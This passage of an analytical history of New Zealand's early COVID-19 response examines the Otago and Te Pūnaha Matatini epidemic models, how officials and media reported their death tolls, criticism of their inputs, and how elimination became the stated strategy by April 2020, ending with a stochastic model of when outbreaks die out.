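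The number of hospital patients rises more than fourfold because Wilson raised the share who need hospital from 1 to 4.4 per cent. He took the 4.4 per cent from the British modellers, who had applied it to everyone infected, but he applied it only to people who fall sick. Applying it to everyone infected would have given about 218,000 hospital patients.

The higher death rate also depends on the hospital figure. Wilson assumed that a quarter of hospital patients would need intensive care and that, with ICUs overloaded, three quarters of those would die (4.4% × 25% × 75% = 0.83%). With the 23 March hospital figure of 1 per cent, the same formula gives 0.19 per cent, less than half the death rate the team had used without overload. So the deaths doubled mainly because the hospital figure rose from 1 to 4.4 per cent.

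Wilson warned that even this might be optimistic, because it assumed that intensive care would save about 9,000 people, a quarter of those who needed it. If those 9,000 were all admitted within three months and stayed 10 days each, they would need about 1,000 beds.

### The Te Pūnaha Matatini report of 25 March

James, Hendy and colleagues (2020) adapted the model in *Suppression and Mitigation Strategies for Control of COVID-19 in New Zealand* from the first Otago report, of 13 March. They took their main R0 of 2.5 and the effects of different controls largely from overseas evidence, including the Imperial College study. The simulation starts with 20 infected people on 1 March, adds no later arrivals, and introduces controls after 42 days.

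The Te Pūnaha Matatini modellers also took from the 13 March report the assumption that 5 per cent of infected people need hospital care and that a quarter of those, or 1.25 per cent of all infected people, need intensive care. The Otago team had since cut its hospital figure sharply, so two models published within days of each other used very different rates of severe illness, though both rates came from that team.

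James and colleagues allowed for 500 ICU beds, including temporary ones in other parts of hospitals. If 1.25 per cent of infected people need a bed, 500 beds are full when 40,000 people have the virus at once, or 0.8 per cent of the population. With 221 beds the limit would be under 18,000. The team noted a higher rate of intensive care in American data, from 3.3 to 7.8 per cent of confirmed cases, but reasoned that such data miss many infections.

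In this model, unlike Otago's, the death rate rises when hospitals are full. It is 1 per cent for infections within ICU capacity and 2 per cent for infections beyond it. If 100,000 people are infected at once, the 40,000 within ICU capacity face a 1 per cent risk of dying and the other 60,000 face a 2 per cent risk, an average of 1.6 per cent.

The researchers then tested controls lasting 400 days. The death tolls below are their percentages applied to a population of 5 million.

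| Controls | Rc | Infected when controls end | Deaths by then | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 89% | 83,500 | 89% |
| Schools and universities closed | 2.3 | 86% | 79,500 | 86% |
| Isolation of cases | 2.0 | 80% | 72,000 | 80% |
| Isolation and household quarantine | 1.75 | 71% | 62,500 | 71% |
| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 1.2 | 6.8% | 3,000 | 88% |
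| All of these | 0.75 | 0.04% | 20 | 89% |

James and colleagues estimated that, without controls, patients would need more than ten times the available hospital capacity. With isolation and household quarantine, demand would still be at least six times capacity. Only the two strictest packages of controls would keep demand within capacity. When those controls ended, an epidemic about as large as the uncontrolled one would follow, because almost nobody would be immune. They concluded that suppression "can only delay an epidemic not prevent it".

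This conclusion is partly due to the type of model, in which infections, as in CovidSIM, never quite reach zero. With an Rc of 0.75, 1,000 cases would shrink to less than one within 400 days, even if rounds of infection were two weeks apart. In a real country, the strictest controls in the table would therefore probably have achieved elimination, if border controls had kept out new infections.

The report gives inconsistent figures for how well these strict packages work. In the text, isolation, household quarantine and distancing together reduce Rc to 1.3, and adding school and university closures reduces it to 1.2. The table of results lists 1.2 and 0.75 for the same packages. Later, when the team tests mitigation, the package without school closures has an Rc of 0.75. The results fit the values in the table better, since only an Rc below 1 could keep infections to 0.04 per cent of the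 population for 400 days. The difference matters because infections grow at an Rc of 1.2 and shrink at 0.75, and the team's case against mitigation depends on which of these a country can achieve.

### Testing mitigation

James and colleagues tested a form of mitigation meant to use hospital capacity as fully as possible. Isolation of cases and household quarantine stay in place throughout and hold Rc at 1.75. When covid-19 patients fill the 500 ICU beds, the government adds strong controls that bring Rc down to 0.75. It lifts them when half the beds are empty again, and infections start to rise. The cycle repeats until enough people are immune.

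In the model this works, but takes about 750 days. The first period of strong controls lasts three to four months. In the simplest epidemic models, infections rise or fall at a rate proportional to the gap between Rc and 1, so at an Rc of 0.75 they fall only a third as fast as they rise at 1.75. People would therefore spend about three quarters of the time under strong controls at first. The periods get shorter as immunity builds up.

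The researchers then varied the strength of the strong controls and the information that triggers them.

| Rc under strong controls | When strong controls start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | ICUs full | Demand stays within capacity |
| 1.2 | ICUs full | Demand exceeds capacity, though the peak is much lower than without controls |
| 1.2 | ICUs half full | Slightly better |
| 1.5 | ICUs half full | Demand far exceeds capacity, and 1% of the population dies |
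| 0.75 | ICUs full, judged from confirmed cases | Demand overshoots capacity |
| 0.75 | Earlier, judged from confirmed cases | The earlier start makes up for the delay |
| 1.5 | Earlier, judged from confirmed cases | Hospitals are overwhelmed, and the death rate doubles |

The tests with confirmed cases are more realistic, because a government learns of infections only when people test positive. Starting the strong controls earlier solves this problem only if they make infections fall. In the team's text, the controls start when ICUs are 50 per cent full, but the figure in the chart's caption is 80 per cent, so it is unclear how large a safety margin the model needed.

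The researchers described a toll of 1 per cent of the population, or 50,000 people, as almost double the toll when mitigation works. More than 25,000 New Zealanders would therefore die even if mitigation worked and every ICU patient received a bed. If 1 per cent of infected people died, little more than half the population would have caught the virus, which is probably not enough to prevent another wave if people also stopped isolating cases and quarantining households.

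The test suggests that flattening the curve would not avoid very strict controls, as it had seemed to, because a country can hold infections at the limit of its hospitals only if it can push Rc below 1 whenever it needs to. Such a country could use the same controls while it had a few hundred infections instead of 40,000. Riley had reached much the same conclusion in London nine days earlier by reasoning from the reproduction number. James and colleagues showed it using figures for New Zealand's population and hospital beds, and added the problem of late information.

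Doubts about whether the controls would work apply to suppression too. In the team's comparison of case numbers abroad, only China and South Korea had brought Rc below 1 by 20 March, and Italy's lockdown had not yet visibly done so. But suppression leaves more room for error. If the strictest measures reduce Rc only to 1.2, starting them early still keeps patients within hospital capacity for 400 days, with about 3,000 deaths. Under mitigation, the same measures start when hospitals are already full, and demand keeps rising.

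The researchers also argued that starting with suppression left more options open. A country could change to mitigation later, perhaps after another country had shown how to do it, but changing from mitigation to suppression would be difficult or impossible because the virus would already be widespread. Suppression might also allow time for a vaccine or treatment, although nobody could promise either in March 2020.

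James and colleagues described a third possibility. If strong controls reduced cases "to a handful", and the country had strict border measures, widespread testing and contact tracing, people might go back to school and work for long periods. They likened this to the switching strategy, but with the aim of keeping cases near zero instead of near intensive care capacity. They did not model this possibility or call it elimination.

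### Why the death tolls differ

| | Otago, 23 March | Otago worst case, 24 March | Te Pūnaha Matatini, 25 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 (also tested 2 and 3) |
| Infected people who need hospital | 0.67% | 2.9% | 5% |
| Infected people who need intensive care | 0.17% | 0.74% | 1.25% |
| ICU beds | 221, or 442 if doubled | 221, or 442 if doubled | 500 |
| People infected at once when the beds are full | 132,000 (with 221 beds) | 30,000 (with 221 beds) | 40,000 |
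| Infected people who die | 0.3% | 0.56% | 1%, or 2% beyond ICU capacity |
| Highest death toll | 14,400 | 27,600 | 83,500 |

Te Pūnaha Matatini's highest death toll is 5.8 times the Otago team's figure of 23 March, although slightly fewer people catch the virus. Its basic death rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.3, which makes the toll 3.3 times as high. Te Pūnaha Matatini's model also assumes that people are twice as likely to die once hospitals are full. That assumption accounts for almost half the deaths in the uncontrolled epidemic, and without it the toll would be about 44,500.

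Neither team had New Zealand data to support its rates, because the country had not yet recorded a death. But their disagreement had little effect on the choice between strategies. Even with the Otago figure for severe illness, the lowest of the three, an epidemic with the most plausible R0 and modest controls would have required more than seven times the country's 221 beds.

### The release on 31 March

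The ministry published the Otago reports on 31 March, six days into the lockdown. New Zealand had 647 cases that day, with 14 people in hospital and two in intensive care, according to MiNDFOOD. In the statement carried by Scoop, Bloomfield said the models showed "a stark choice" between letting the virus spread unchecked and taking firm measures to save lives.

The ministry presented the results as scenarios, but he also said the modelling was "still predicting" a possible heavy toll even with the strong measures in place. The Otago death tolls with controls assumed cuts in contacts of 25 and 50 per cent, and neither figure was an estimate of what Level 4 would achieve. The Ministry of Health was more careful on its page for the reports, warning that the share of people who would need hospital care or die was still fairly unclear.

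News organisations chose different numbers from the same reports. RNZ led with 14,000 deaths and noted that Te Pūnaha Matatini's figure was 80,000. Wilson told its listeners that New Zealand was on track for the best case because of the government's measures. The next morning, RNZ introduced an interview with him, *Modelling the Covid-19 virus* (2020), by calling the worst case, 27,600 deaths, "devastating". An NZ Herald editorial treated the modelling as a warning "with a sheen of hope".

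The Spinoff began its article by reporting more than 35,000 deaths in the worst case, although it gave the correct figure of 27,600 two paragraphs later. The larger number probably came from the estimate that 36,600 people would need intensive care.

David Clark, the health minister, seems to have made a similar mistake in Parliament's Epidemic Response Committee that morning. The Spinoff reported him as saying that with 25 per cent fewer contacts, 1.1 million people would become ill and 12,700 would die. The death toll matches the Otago scenario with an R0 of 2.5, but in that scenario 2.83 million people fall ill and 1.1 million seek medical advice.

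Clark also told the committee that, despite its measures, the country faced a major challenge to avoid "tens of thousands of deaths". That figure was consistent with the worst case and with Te Pūnaha Matatini's modelling, but every scenario in the main Otago report had fewer than 15,000 deaths.

### Criticism of the inputs

Some critics thought the numbers were inflated. Newsroom's *Lockdowns spark bad faith backlash* (2020) reported that the broadcaster Mike Hosking, who had demanded a shutdown on the morning before Ardern announced it, accused the government of basing its modelling on numbers from thin air. The Otago team had listed a source or reason for each input. The input closest to a guess, the share of sick people who need hospital, was lower than most other estimates.

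John Gibson, an economist at the University of Waikato, made a more substantial criticism in a note that the economics blog Croaking Cassandra quoted in April. The Otago model assumes that people do not change their behaviour as an epidemic grows, except through the controls the modeller enters. Gibson argued that people would protect themselves as they saw an epidemic unfold, so an epidemic "unchecked" by any change in behaviour was not a plausible alternative to lockdown. Wilson and colleagues had already described their baseline, which included no changes in behaviour, as unrealistic. Their 25 per cent cut in contacts allowed for voluntary changes, but it did not grow as deaths rose.

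Ian Harrison, a former Reserve Bank modeller who worked as Tailrisk Economics, ran CovidSIM himself. Croaking Cassandra's *Coronavirus economics and policy from the mailbox* (2020) printed long extracts from his draft on 16 April. He objected that the Otago team had "grossly overstated" deaths by assuming that nobody would trace and isolate cases. He also thought the range of 8,560 to 14,400 deaths gave a false impression of certainty because it left out the results for an R0 of 1.5, including the scenario with seven deaths. If the researchers did not believe in 1.5, he wrote, they should have tested 2 instead, with 3 as the upper value. He considered 50 to 500 deaths in a year more realistic in his own runs.

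Harrison was right about the range, because the WHO's estimate of R0 began at 2.0 and the report has no result between 1.5 and 2.5, where the outcome changes most. His example of seven deaths is weaker, because the simulation ends before that epidemic peaks.

He was partly right about isolation. The death tolls assume that nobody isolates cases, and the ministry's statement did not mention this. But Wilson and colleagues had included isolation when they calculated how to delay the peak. With an R0 of 2.5 and half of all sick people isolated, the epidemic still peaked within the year unless people also cut their contacts by more than 41 per cent for nine months.

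That result is hard to reconcile with the effect Harrison found. Gibson later wrote, in a paper quoted in Croaking Cassandra's *Choices and options, public and private* (2020), that deaths fell by 96 per cent when Harrison set the success of tracing and isolation at 50 per cent. A fall that large probably also depended on other settings, such as a lower R0, longer controls or more places in isolation wards. Harrison was also describing a response that worked, while the ministry had commissioned the Otago report to plan for one that had failed.

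Harrison had tried to contact the Otago researchers, but had received no response by the time the blog published his extracts.

Gibson also argued that nobody can tell from the first weeks of data in an epidemic which forecast is right. He cited work by Korolev in which SEIR models fitted the early American data equally well but forecast anything from about 30,000 deaths to more than a million. Nobody could have told from New Zealand's case numbers in late March whether 0.3 or 1 per cent of infected people would die, since deaths come weeks after infections and the country had only just recorded its first death.

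In mid-2020 other academics, including Thornley and Sundborn, argued in *COVID-19 forecast errors wrecked Govt decision-making* that both teams had set the death rate too high. They cited antibody studies that put it between 0.03 and 0.5 per cent. The Otago figure of 0.3 per cent is within that range, so their objection applies mainly to Te Pūnaha Matatini's 1 and 2 per cent. They also thought many people already had some immunity from common cold coronaviruses, because about a third of people in some studies had immune cells that reacted to the new virus. Such a reaction does not show that a person cannot catch the virus or pass it on.

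They also complained that neither team had counted years of life lost, which would have given less weight to deaths among older people. The Otago researchers had at least reported in their summary that 89 per cent of deaths would be among people aged 60 and over.

Evidence available during the lockdown suggested a higher death rate than the Otago team had used. On 3 April Baker and colleagues cited an estimate from China that 0.66 per cent of infected people die, with a range of 0.39 to 1.33 per cent. At 0.66 per cent, the team's highest estimate would have been about 31,500 deaths instead of 14,400.

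## Late March to mid-April: elimination becomes the stated aim

When Cabinet agreed to the lockdown on 23 March 2020, officials called the strategy "suppression" and the Otago modellers called it "eradication". "Elimination" soon replaced both terms. Ministers described it as their overall strategy on 9 April, and Cabinet noted their conclusions on 14 April. Until then, and to some extent afterwards, officials spoke of both ending transmission and slowing it.

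### The papers of 30 March

The Cabinet Office's *COVID-19 situation update* (2020), a one-page sheet from the first week of lockdown, refers to both elimination and flattening the curve. Officials wrote that the Level 4 measures supported "our elimination strategy", but they also described modelling in which controls would flatten the peak, or avoid it entirely if the country kept them up. In the model, the controls ended after nine months, "which pushes the peak into March 2021".

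A country that had eliminated the virus and kept it out would have no peak in March 2021. The date seems to come from the Otago scenario in which people halve their contacts for nine months and the epidemic peaks in week 50, or mid-March 2021. The officials counted 533 ventilated intensive care beds in public hospitals, far fewer than the 937 patients on that scenario's worst day. Halving contacts would therefore delay an overload of the hospitals for a year but not prevent it.

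They also counted 84 usable spaces in private hospitals and elsewhere. The next day, a parliamentary committee heard that there were 247 private beds, according to the NZ Herald. On 29 March only two covid-19 patients were in intensive care.

The Ministry of Health working paper of 30 March treats elimination as one of six possible strategies.

| Strategy | What happens to infections | Who becomes immune before a vaccine | Example or possible use |
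|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Transmission in the country ends, and staff at the border manage new cases tightly | Very few people | Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province |
| Sustained stamp it out | Some cases continue, with R at 1 or less | Few people | Singapore and South Korea |
| Suppression | Small, planned peaks follow one another | Possibly 60% of the population, over time | An option in the Imperial College study |
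| Mitigation | One long, low peak | At least 60% of the population | Sweden, in a light form |
| Sequestration | Healthy people catch the virus within about two months while others stay apart | 70 to 80% of healthy people | None named |
| Keep it out | No cases enter | Nobody | Isolated communities and Pacific islands |

The ministry team did not include an epidemic without controls, because New Zealand was not considering one. The team thought strategies could run side by side. Remote Māori communities might keep the virus out, for instance, while the rest of the country tried to eliminate it. Rest homes and prisons could also shut themselves off during an elimination campaign.

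The team had not finished comparing the risks, benefits and effects on equity, and did not formally recommend a strategy. However, it favoured elimination on timing grounds, writing that New Zealand was probably "best placed to pursue elimination now". Some options would become unavailable as the epidemic developed, although the team thought it might be possible to attempt elimination later. It was also confident that Level 4 brought R below 1, the basic condition for ending transmission.

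The biological case for elimination was less clear-cut. Contact tracers had only slightly more time than with influenza, because the typical gap between one case and the next was less than a day longer. About 12 per cent of covid-19 cases also seemed to be caught from people who did not yet have symptoms, which reduced this advantage.

The team was more definite about hospitals. It wrote that modelling had shown an uncontrolled epidemic would overwhelm the health system, particularly intensive care, and that this had "strongly influenced the pandemic response". The finding was a reason to reject mitigation, but it did not settle whether to hold cases at a low level or try to reach zero.

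### The committee hearing of 31 March

Simon Bridges, the leader of the opposition, chaired the Epidemic Response Committee, which questioned ministers and officials by video while Parliament was not sitting. John Ombler, who ran the response across government, told the committee's first public hearing that "the whole point is to stop person-to-person spread", RNZ reported.

Ombler's written briefing for the committee gave the aim as "stamp it out and elimination". But in *Coronavirus response*, Geof Mortlock, an economic consultant who had worked at the Reserve Bank, wrote that the briefing then described a strategy of suppression, with infections low enough for the health system to cope. He complained that it neither explained what elimination meant nor gave a target for infections or deaths.

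The epidemiologist David Skegg made a similar complaint at the hearing, although he wanted elimination. The Herald reported that he criticised David Clark, the health minister, for talking about containing the virus, suppressing it and reducing transmission but never saying "eliminate". By then "Eliminate" was the official subtitle of Alert Level 4. Skegg said that people should stop talking about flattening the curve and told the committee, "We want to flatline the curve."

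Skegg said that a lockdown on its own was like a pause button. If the country used the time to eliminate the virus, he said, life could return to normal within about a month. Otherwise it faced a shutdown of many months, or a series of shutdowns over a year or more. He called for wider testing, faster contact tracing and quarantine for everyone arriving from overseas. He also wanted the government to have an alternative plan in case elimination failed.

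Bloomfield, the director-general of health, soon confirmed to reporters that elimination was the goal, according to *The missing half of a coherent Covid-19 strategy* (Partridge, 2020). Roger Partridge, writing for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, was not satisfied, because Clark had told the committee that he expected successive "waves" of infection, which would not occur if elimination succeeded.

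Partridge was more worried that elimination had no deadline. If four weeks of lockdown did not work, he wrote, the government could extend it, and the harm from lost jobs and failed businesses might eventually outweigh the benefit. In his answer, Bloomfield clarified the name of the strategy but did not address this objection.

### The argument in the New Zealand Medical Journal

Baker and four colleagues published their case for elimination on 3 April. Two of them, Amanda Kvalsvig and Lucy Telfar-Barnard, were also on the ministry's strategy team and had worked on the Otago report with a third, Nick Wilson. The same few people therefore helped to model the epidemic, set out the government's options and argue for one of them in public. Their use of "eradication" or "elimination" in several documents is not independent evidence of what ministers had decided.

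They first estimated that if 60 per cent of people caught the virus and 0.66 per cent of those died, it would kill 0.4 per cent of the world's population, or about 30 million people. The same share of New Zealand's population would be about 20,000.

For New Zealand, they preferred the Otago estimate of 14,400 deaths and described it as one of the more likely outcomes if elimination failed. But that scenario used an R0 of 3.5, and the Otago team had considered 2.5 most plausible.

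They then compared mitigation, suppression and elimination. Mitigation was overwhelming hospitals abroad, and governments were turning to suppression, which might need a lockdown lasting months until a vaccine or antiviral drug was available. Elimination also required a lockdown, but if it succeeded, the lockdown would end and people could carefully return to normal life while border controls, testing and tracing kept the virus out. A New Zealand without covid-19 would also be safer for its Pacific neighbours once they reopened their borders.

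Baker and colleagues saw "no feasible alternative" to the national lockdown if elimination was to work, mainly because the country needed time to build up its other controls. They also thought the lockdown would quickly get people used to physical distancing.

They listed five elements of an elimination strategy:

- border controls, with high-quality quarantine for arrivals
- rapid testing, isolation of cases, and tracing and quarantine of their contacts
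- handwashing and other hygiene
- intensive physical distancing, which the country could relax if elimination was working
- clear and well-coordinated public information.

Their argument was weakest on precedent. They drew on programmes against measles and rubella, but those rely on vaccines. Their strongest evidence was China's reversal of a large epidemic, and they also cited Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. However, the ministry team, which included two of the same authors, had classed Singapore and South Korea under "sustained stamp it out", a strategy that accepts some continuing cases, so those two countries showed that a government could contain the virus but not that it could eliminate it.

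Baker and colleagues wrote that success was "far from certain" and called the attempt "uncharted waters for public health". They said that hospitals should continue to add intensive care beds and ventilators, and that the country should prepare to switch to suppression or mitigation, with "safe havens" for people at high risk.

### The fallback strategies

Officials were making similar preparations. On 4 April Peter Crabtree's strategy team put together slides for ministers that called elimination "our best shot" and listed two strategies to try if it failed. The slides were later released in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Official Information Act request relating to internal analysis relating to exit options* (2020).

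The next choice was sustained stamping out. The country would stay at Level 2 and sometimes move higher to control outbreaks. If that also failed, officials would turn to suppression, tightening and loosening the rules to keep patient numbers within hospital capacity. They called suppression "largely untried, and risky". It was much like the series of small peaks that Bloomfield had favoured on 18 March, but two and a half weeks later officials regarded it as a last resort.

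They compared five strategies over a year, using rounded estimates from the Otago and Te Pūnaha Matatini models.

| Strategy | Infections | ICU admissions | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 3.2 to 4.5 million | 10,000 to 60,000 | 15,000 to 70,000 | No estimate |
| Mitigation | 0.6 to 2.2 million | 2,000 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 9,000 | Up to 10% of GDP |
| Suppression | Up to 400,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 400 to 800 | Up to 25% of annual GDP |
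| Sustained stamp it out | Depends on contact tracing | Very low | Very low | 1% of annual GDP for each month at Level 2 |
| Elimination | Depends on how quickly it succeeds | None from local spread once it succeeds | Almost certainly the fewest | 3% of annual GDP for each month at Level 4, and 1% for each month with the border closed |

The estimates for mitigation look too favourable. Even 2.2 million infections would mean that only 44 per cent of the population had been infected, well short of the 60 per cent that officials thought necessary for herd immunity, so the virus could spread again when the controls ended. James and colleagues had found that more than 25,000 people would die even if mitigation worked as planned.

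On these figures, hospitals could still have run out of beds. If 6,000 patients each spent 10 days in intensive care during a three-month wave, they would fill about 660 beds on average, and more at the peak. The lower estimate of 2,000 patients over five months would fill only about 130 beds on average. Officials nevertheless expected mitigation to overwhelm the health system for several months.

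Officials estimated that elimination, with one month at Level 4 and a year with the border closed, would cost about 15 per cent of GDP, compared with up to 10 per cent for mitigation. In their summary, they nevertheless wrote that elimination would be best for the economy if it succeeded quickly.

Elimination does better against the other strategies. A year of stamping out, with one month at Level 4 and eleven at Level 2, would cost about 14 per cent. Officials left the border closure out of that estimate, although they wrote that stamping out also needed border restrictions. Including the closure would raise the cost to about 26 per cent. These sums are crude because the losses may overlap, but they suggest that the case against mitigation depended mainly on the deaths it would cause. Officials noted that ministers had made saving lives the priority.

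Neither modelling team had yet estimated the probability that elimination would work, and officials did not give one either. Officials said the country could sustain Level 4 for the first four weeks, but that continuing beyond roughly six or eight weeks would be much harder, because the economy would weaken and people would begin to break the rules.

The public could not see any of this analysis until July. On 8 April, Mortlock complained that the government had not set out the costs and benefits of elimination against the alternatives. He was right that it had not published such a comparison, though ministers had received a rough one only days before.

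Mortlock also called elimination unrealistic and compared it to a target of zero road deaths, which a country could reach only by almost banning cars or setting absurdly low speed limits. However, the speed limits would have to stay because new crashes happen every day, whereas a country can lift most of its domestic covid-19 restrictions once the last chain of infection has ended, since the virus can then return only from abroad. It would still need border controls, which officials estimated to be expensive.

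### The evidence by 9 April

On 9 April, ministers considered a paper from the Office of the Prime Minister in which Ardern wrote that New Zealand had "an opportunity that few other countries have" to eliminate the virus. She attributed this to the country's early action, its geography and the late arrival of the virus.

By 8 April New Zealand had found only 1,210 confirmed and probable cases. Of these, 41 per cent had caught the virus overseas and 43 per cent were contacts of a known case. Officials attributed 2 per cent to community transmission but were still investigating another 14 per cent, about 170 people. Twelve patients were in hospital, four of them in intensive care.

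Skegg had warned on 31 March that the share of cases attributed to community transmission was "meaningless", because doctors mostly tested people who had travelled or had met a known case. Officials then widened the testing criteria to include people with neither link. Laboratories did 3,631 tests on 3 April, about twice the daily rate of the week before the change. Of all tests to 8 April, 2.6 per cent were positive, and that proportion was falling as testing grew. This made a large hidden epidemic less likely, although Ardern acknowledged that areas with few recorded cases needed more testing.

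The closed border kept out most new infections, but about 200 New Zealanders a day were still coming home. Until early April, most of those without symptoms could isolate themselves at home. Skegg told the committee on 7 April that the lockdown would have to last longer unless the government enforced border quarantine more strictly. He agreed with Baker that New Zealand could be the only western country to eliminate covid-19, according to RNZ's *Health Minister David Clark in the hot seat* (2020). Bloomfield told the same hearing that wider quarantine was being considered. Two days later, Ardern wrote that all arrivals now spent two weeks in quarantine or managed isolation.

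**Slower growth** was the third encouraging sign. The total number of cases had doubled in eight days, while officials expected it to double about every three days in an uncontrolled epidemic. This comparison understates the progress, because a running total never falls. A rise from 605 to 1,210 cases in eight days averages about 76 new cases a day. If that daily number stayed the same, the total would double again in 16 days, even though the outbreak was no longer growing.

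Contact tracing had improved too. Officials estimated that tracers could handle 100 cases a day, up from 10 in mid-March, and each case now had about seven contacts. The government was much better equipped to eliminate the virus than when it ordered the lockdown.

Even under an elimination strategy, Ardern's paper allowed for another 12 to 18 months of moving between alert levels. She cited modelling that showed New Zealand returning to Level 4 several times if Level 3 did not slow the virus enough. If elimination failed, she wrote, the country would spend much longer under restrictions and suffer greater social and economic damage.

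### When New Zealand adopted elimination

Baker and colleagues wrote in September 2020 that New Zealand had committed to elimination on 23 March. The Public Health Communication Centre, which publishes briefings by public health researchers, also dates the strategy from March 2020.

There is good evidence that elimination was already the aim in late March. Officials told Cabinet on 23 March that the main objective was to stop community transmission, not just slow it, and the Otago team referred to an "eradication strategy" in a report for the ministry that day. On 9 April, ministers noted that they had declared the lockdown "in an attempt to eliminate" the virus.

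But ministers approved that description two weeks after the lockdown began, and the Cabinet paper of 23 March had called the strategy suppression. Baker and colleagues concede that when the country chose elimination, nobody had fully set out what the strategy involved or the reasons for it. Their date therefore fits the decision to take measures strong enough for elimination better than a formal decision to aim for zero cases.

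LSE's *How New Zealand eliminated Covid-19* (2021) dates the government's adoption of elimination later, to when the lockdown seemed to be working better than anyone had expected and Ardern realised that nothing less would protect the health system. The papers of late March support a later date, since officials were still describing a delayed peak, the ministry team was comparing six strategies, and Clark was talking about waves.

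Slowing case growth explains the choice of elimination less well, because officials named it as the strategy before they had that evidence. They used the phrase "our elimination strategy" within days of the start of lockdown, and by 4 April they had ranked elimination first. People usually take four to six days to develop symptoms, and longer to get a test result, so case numbers could not yet have shown much effect of the lockdown when officials began using the phrase. Even on 9 April, Ardern described the signs as encouraging but very early. The slowdown probably did make ministers more confident in elimination.

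The documents therefore suggest that the change was gradual. On 23 March Cabinet chose measures that could end transmission. By the end of the month officials were calling this elimination, and on 9 April ministers adopted the word as the name of their overall strategy. The Spinoff reported that the royal commission that later examined the response could not identify an exact starting date either, because the government had never communicated the strategy adequately.

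The word "elimination" added to the confusion. On 24 April, Wiles explained in *What do we mean when we talk about the ‘elimination’ of Covid-19?* (2020) that scientists do not always use it in its everyday sense. Three days later, Ardern said that New Zealand had "currently" eliminated the virus, and foreign newspapers reported a victory. Bloomfield had to correct that impression the next day, according to RNZ's *Jargon to blame for confusion over Covid-19 'elimination'* (2020). He said in Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2020) that elimination was "not a point in time" but an ongoing effort.

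In *The need for a robust scientific definition for the elimination of COVID-19*, Baker, Wilson and colleagues (2020) asked on 4 May for a definition that others could check, with enough testing to support it. They noted that the government had adopted the goal of elimination without fully describing how it would reach it. In September Baker and colleagues suggested a criterion of perhaps 28 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period. People who had caught the virus abroad and were in quarantine would not count.

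## April to June: modelling elimination and leaving lockdown

By 9 April ministers had made elimination their aim, but the models they had used in March were designed to forecast a large epidemic and could not be used to estimate the chance of elimination succeeding. The government now had a small outbreak, and needed to know how long a lockdown would take to end it and how to tell when it was over.

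### Why a smooth curve never reaches zero

The SEIR models of March tracked averages, so infections could shrink to a fraction of a person but never reach zero, and the modelled epidemic grew back from that fraction when the controls ended. In reality, the number of infected people is always a whole number, and an outbreak ends if the last infected person does not pass the virus on.

Some infected people infect more people than average and others infect fewer. These differences mostly cancel out among 10,000 infected people, but when only ten are infected, chance can decide whether the outbreak grows or dies out.

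### How the stochastic model works

The Te Pūnaha Matatini team finished a different kind of model on 9 April. In *A stochastic model for COVID-19 spread*, Plank, Binny and colleagues (2020) simulated infected people individually and randomly varied how many others each one infected. A stochastic model includes randomness, so its results differ from run to run even with the same inputs.

In the model, two thirds of infected people develop clear symptoms and, without controls, infect three others each on average. The remaining third have mild symptoms or none, infect 1.5 others each on average and never appear in the case counts. Together these figures give an R0 of 2.5. The model draws the number each person infects from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events occur. Without controls, about 5 per cent of people with clear symptoms infect nobody, as do about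 22 per cent of those with mild symptoms or none.

The timing is random too. People pass on the virus an average of five days after catching it, and 90 per cent of infections happen between two and 8.4 days. Symptoms take an average of 5.5 days to appear. People with symptoms then isolate after another 2.2 days if isolation is fast, or six days if it is slow. The 2.2-day figure was the average for cases caught in New Zealand. Isolation reduces their remaining infectiousness by only 35 per cent.

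A typical case therefore isolates nearly eight days after infection, when most of the people they will infect have already caught the virus. This is why fast isolation lowers the average number of infections per case only from 2.5 to 2.3. The model does not include traced contacts who stay at home before they fall ill, so it probably understates the effect of good contact tracing.

The team started the simulations with 501 real cases whose date of arrival from overseas was known, and added about 250 undetected infections. It ran each scenario 50 times and took the probability of elimination to be the share of runs in which every infection died out.

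### A small example

The chance that an outbreak dies out is easy to calculate in a simpler version, where everyone infects a Poisson-distributed number of others with the same average, R. A person infects nobody with probability e^(−R), which is 8 per cent if R is 2.5. A chain of infection also ends if the person infects others but all of their chains end. If q is the probability that a chain started by one person eventually ends, then:

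q = e^(−R × (1 − q))

The probability q that a chain of infection eventually ends is the smallest solution of the equation. If R is 1 or less, q is 1, so every chain ends. If R is 1.2, q is 0.69, and if R is 2.5, q is 0.11. Separate chains end independently, so the probability that all of them end is q raised to the power of the number of chains. With ten chains and an R of 1.2, this is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2 per cent.

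When R is below 1, applying the same formula one round of infection at a time shows how long the chains of infection take to end. The table uses an interval of five days between rounds.

| R | Time allowed | 1 chain | 10 chains | 100 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30 days | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |
| 0.65 | 30 days | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.65 | 60 days | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |
| 1.2 | No limit | 69% | 2% | Almost 0 |
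| 2.5 | No limit | 11% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

With an R of 0.65, a month is usually long enough to end ten chains of transmission but hardly ever long enough to end 100. If the country then relaxes its controls and R rises to 1.2, a single remaining chain will probably die out, but ten almost certainly will not all die out. A lockdown therefore has to last until very few chains are left.

Real outbreaks vary more than this, because some people infect dozens of others and many infect nobody. Plank and colleagues pointed out that this variation makes an outbreak more likely to die out, but makes those that survive grow faster.

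### What the model showed about the lockdown

Plank and colleagues tested optimistic, realistic and pessimistic assumptions about how well the alert levels worked, with fast or slow isolation of cases. In each scenario the country moved from Level 4 to Level 3.

| Days at Level 4 | Assumptions | R at Level 4 | R at Level 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Pessimistic, slow isolation | 0.87 | 1.45 | Outbreak |
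| 28 | Realistic, slow isolation | 0.77 | 1.26 | Outbreak |
| 28 | Realistic, fast isolation | 0.74 | 1.21 | Outbreak |
| 28 | Optimistic, slow isolation | 0.68 | 1.06 | Outbreak |
| 28 | Optimistic, fast isolation | 0.65 | 1.03 | Contained |
| 45 | Optimistic, fast isolation | 0.65 | 1.03 | Contained |
| 90 | Optimistic, fast isolation | 0.65 | 1.03 | Elimination in about half of runs |

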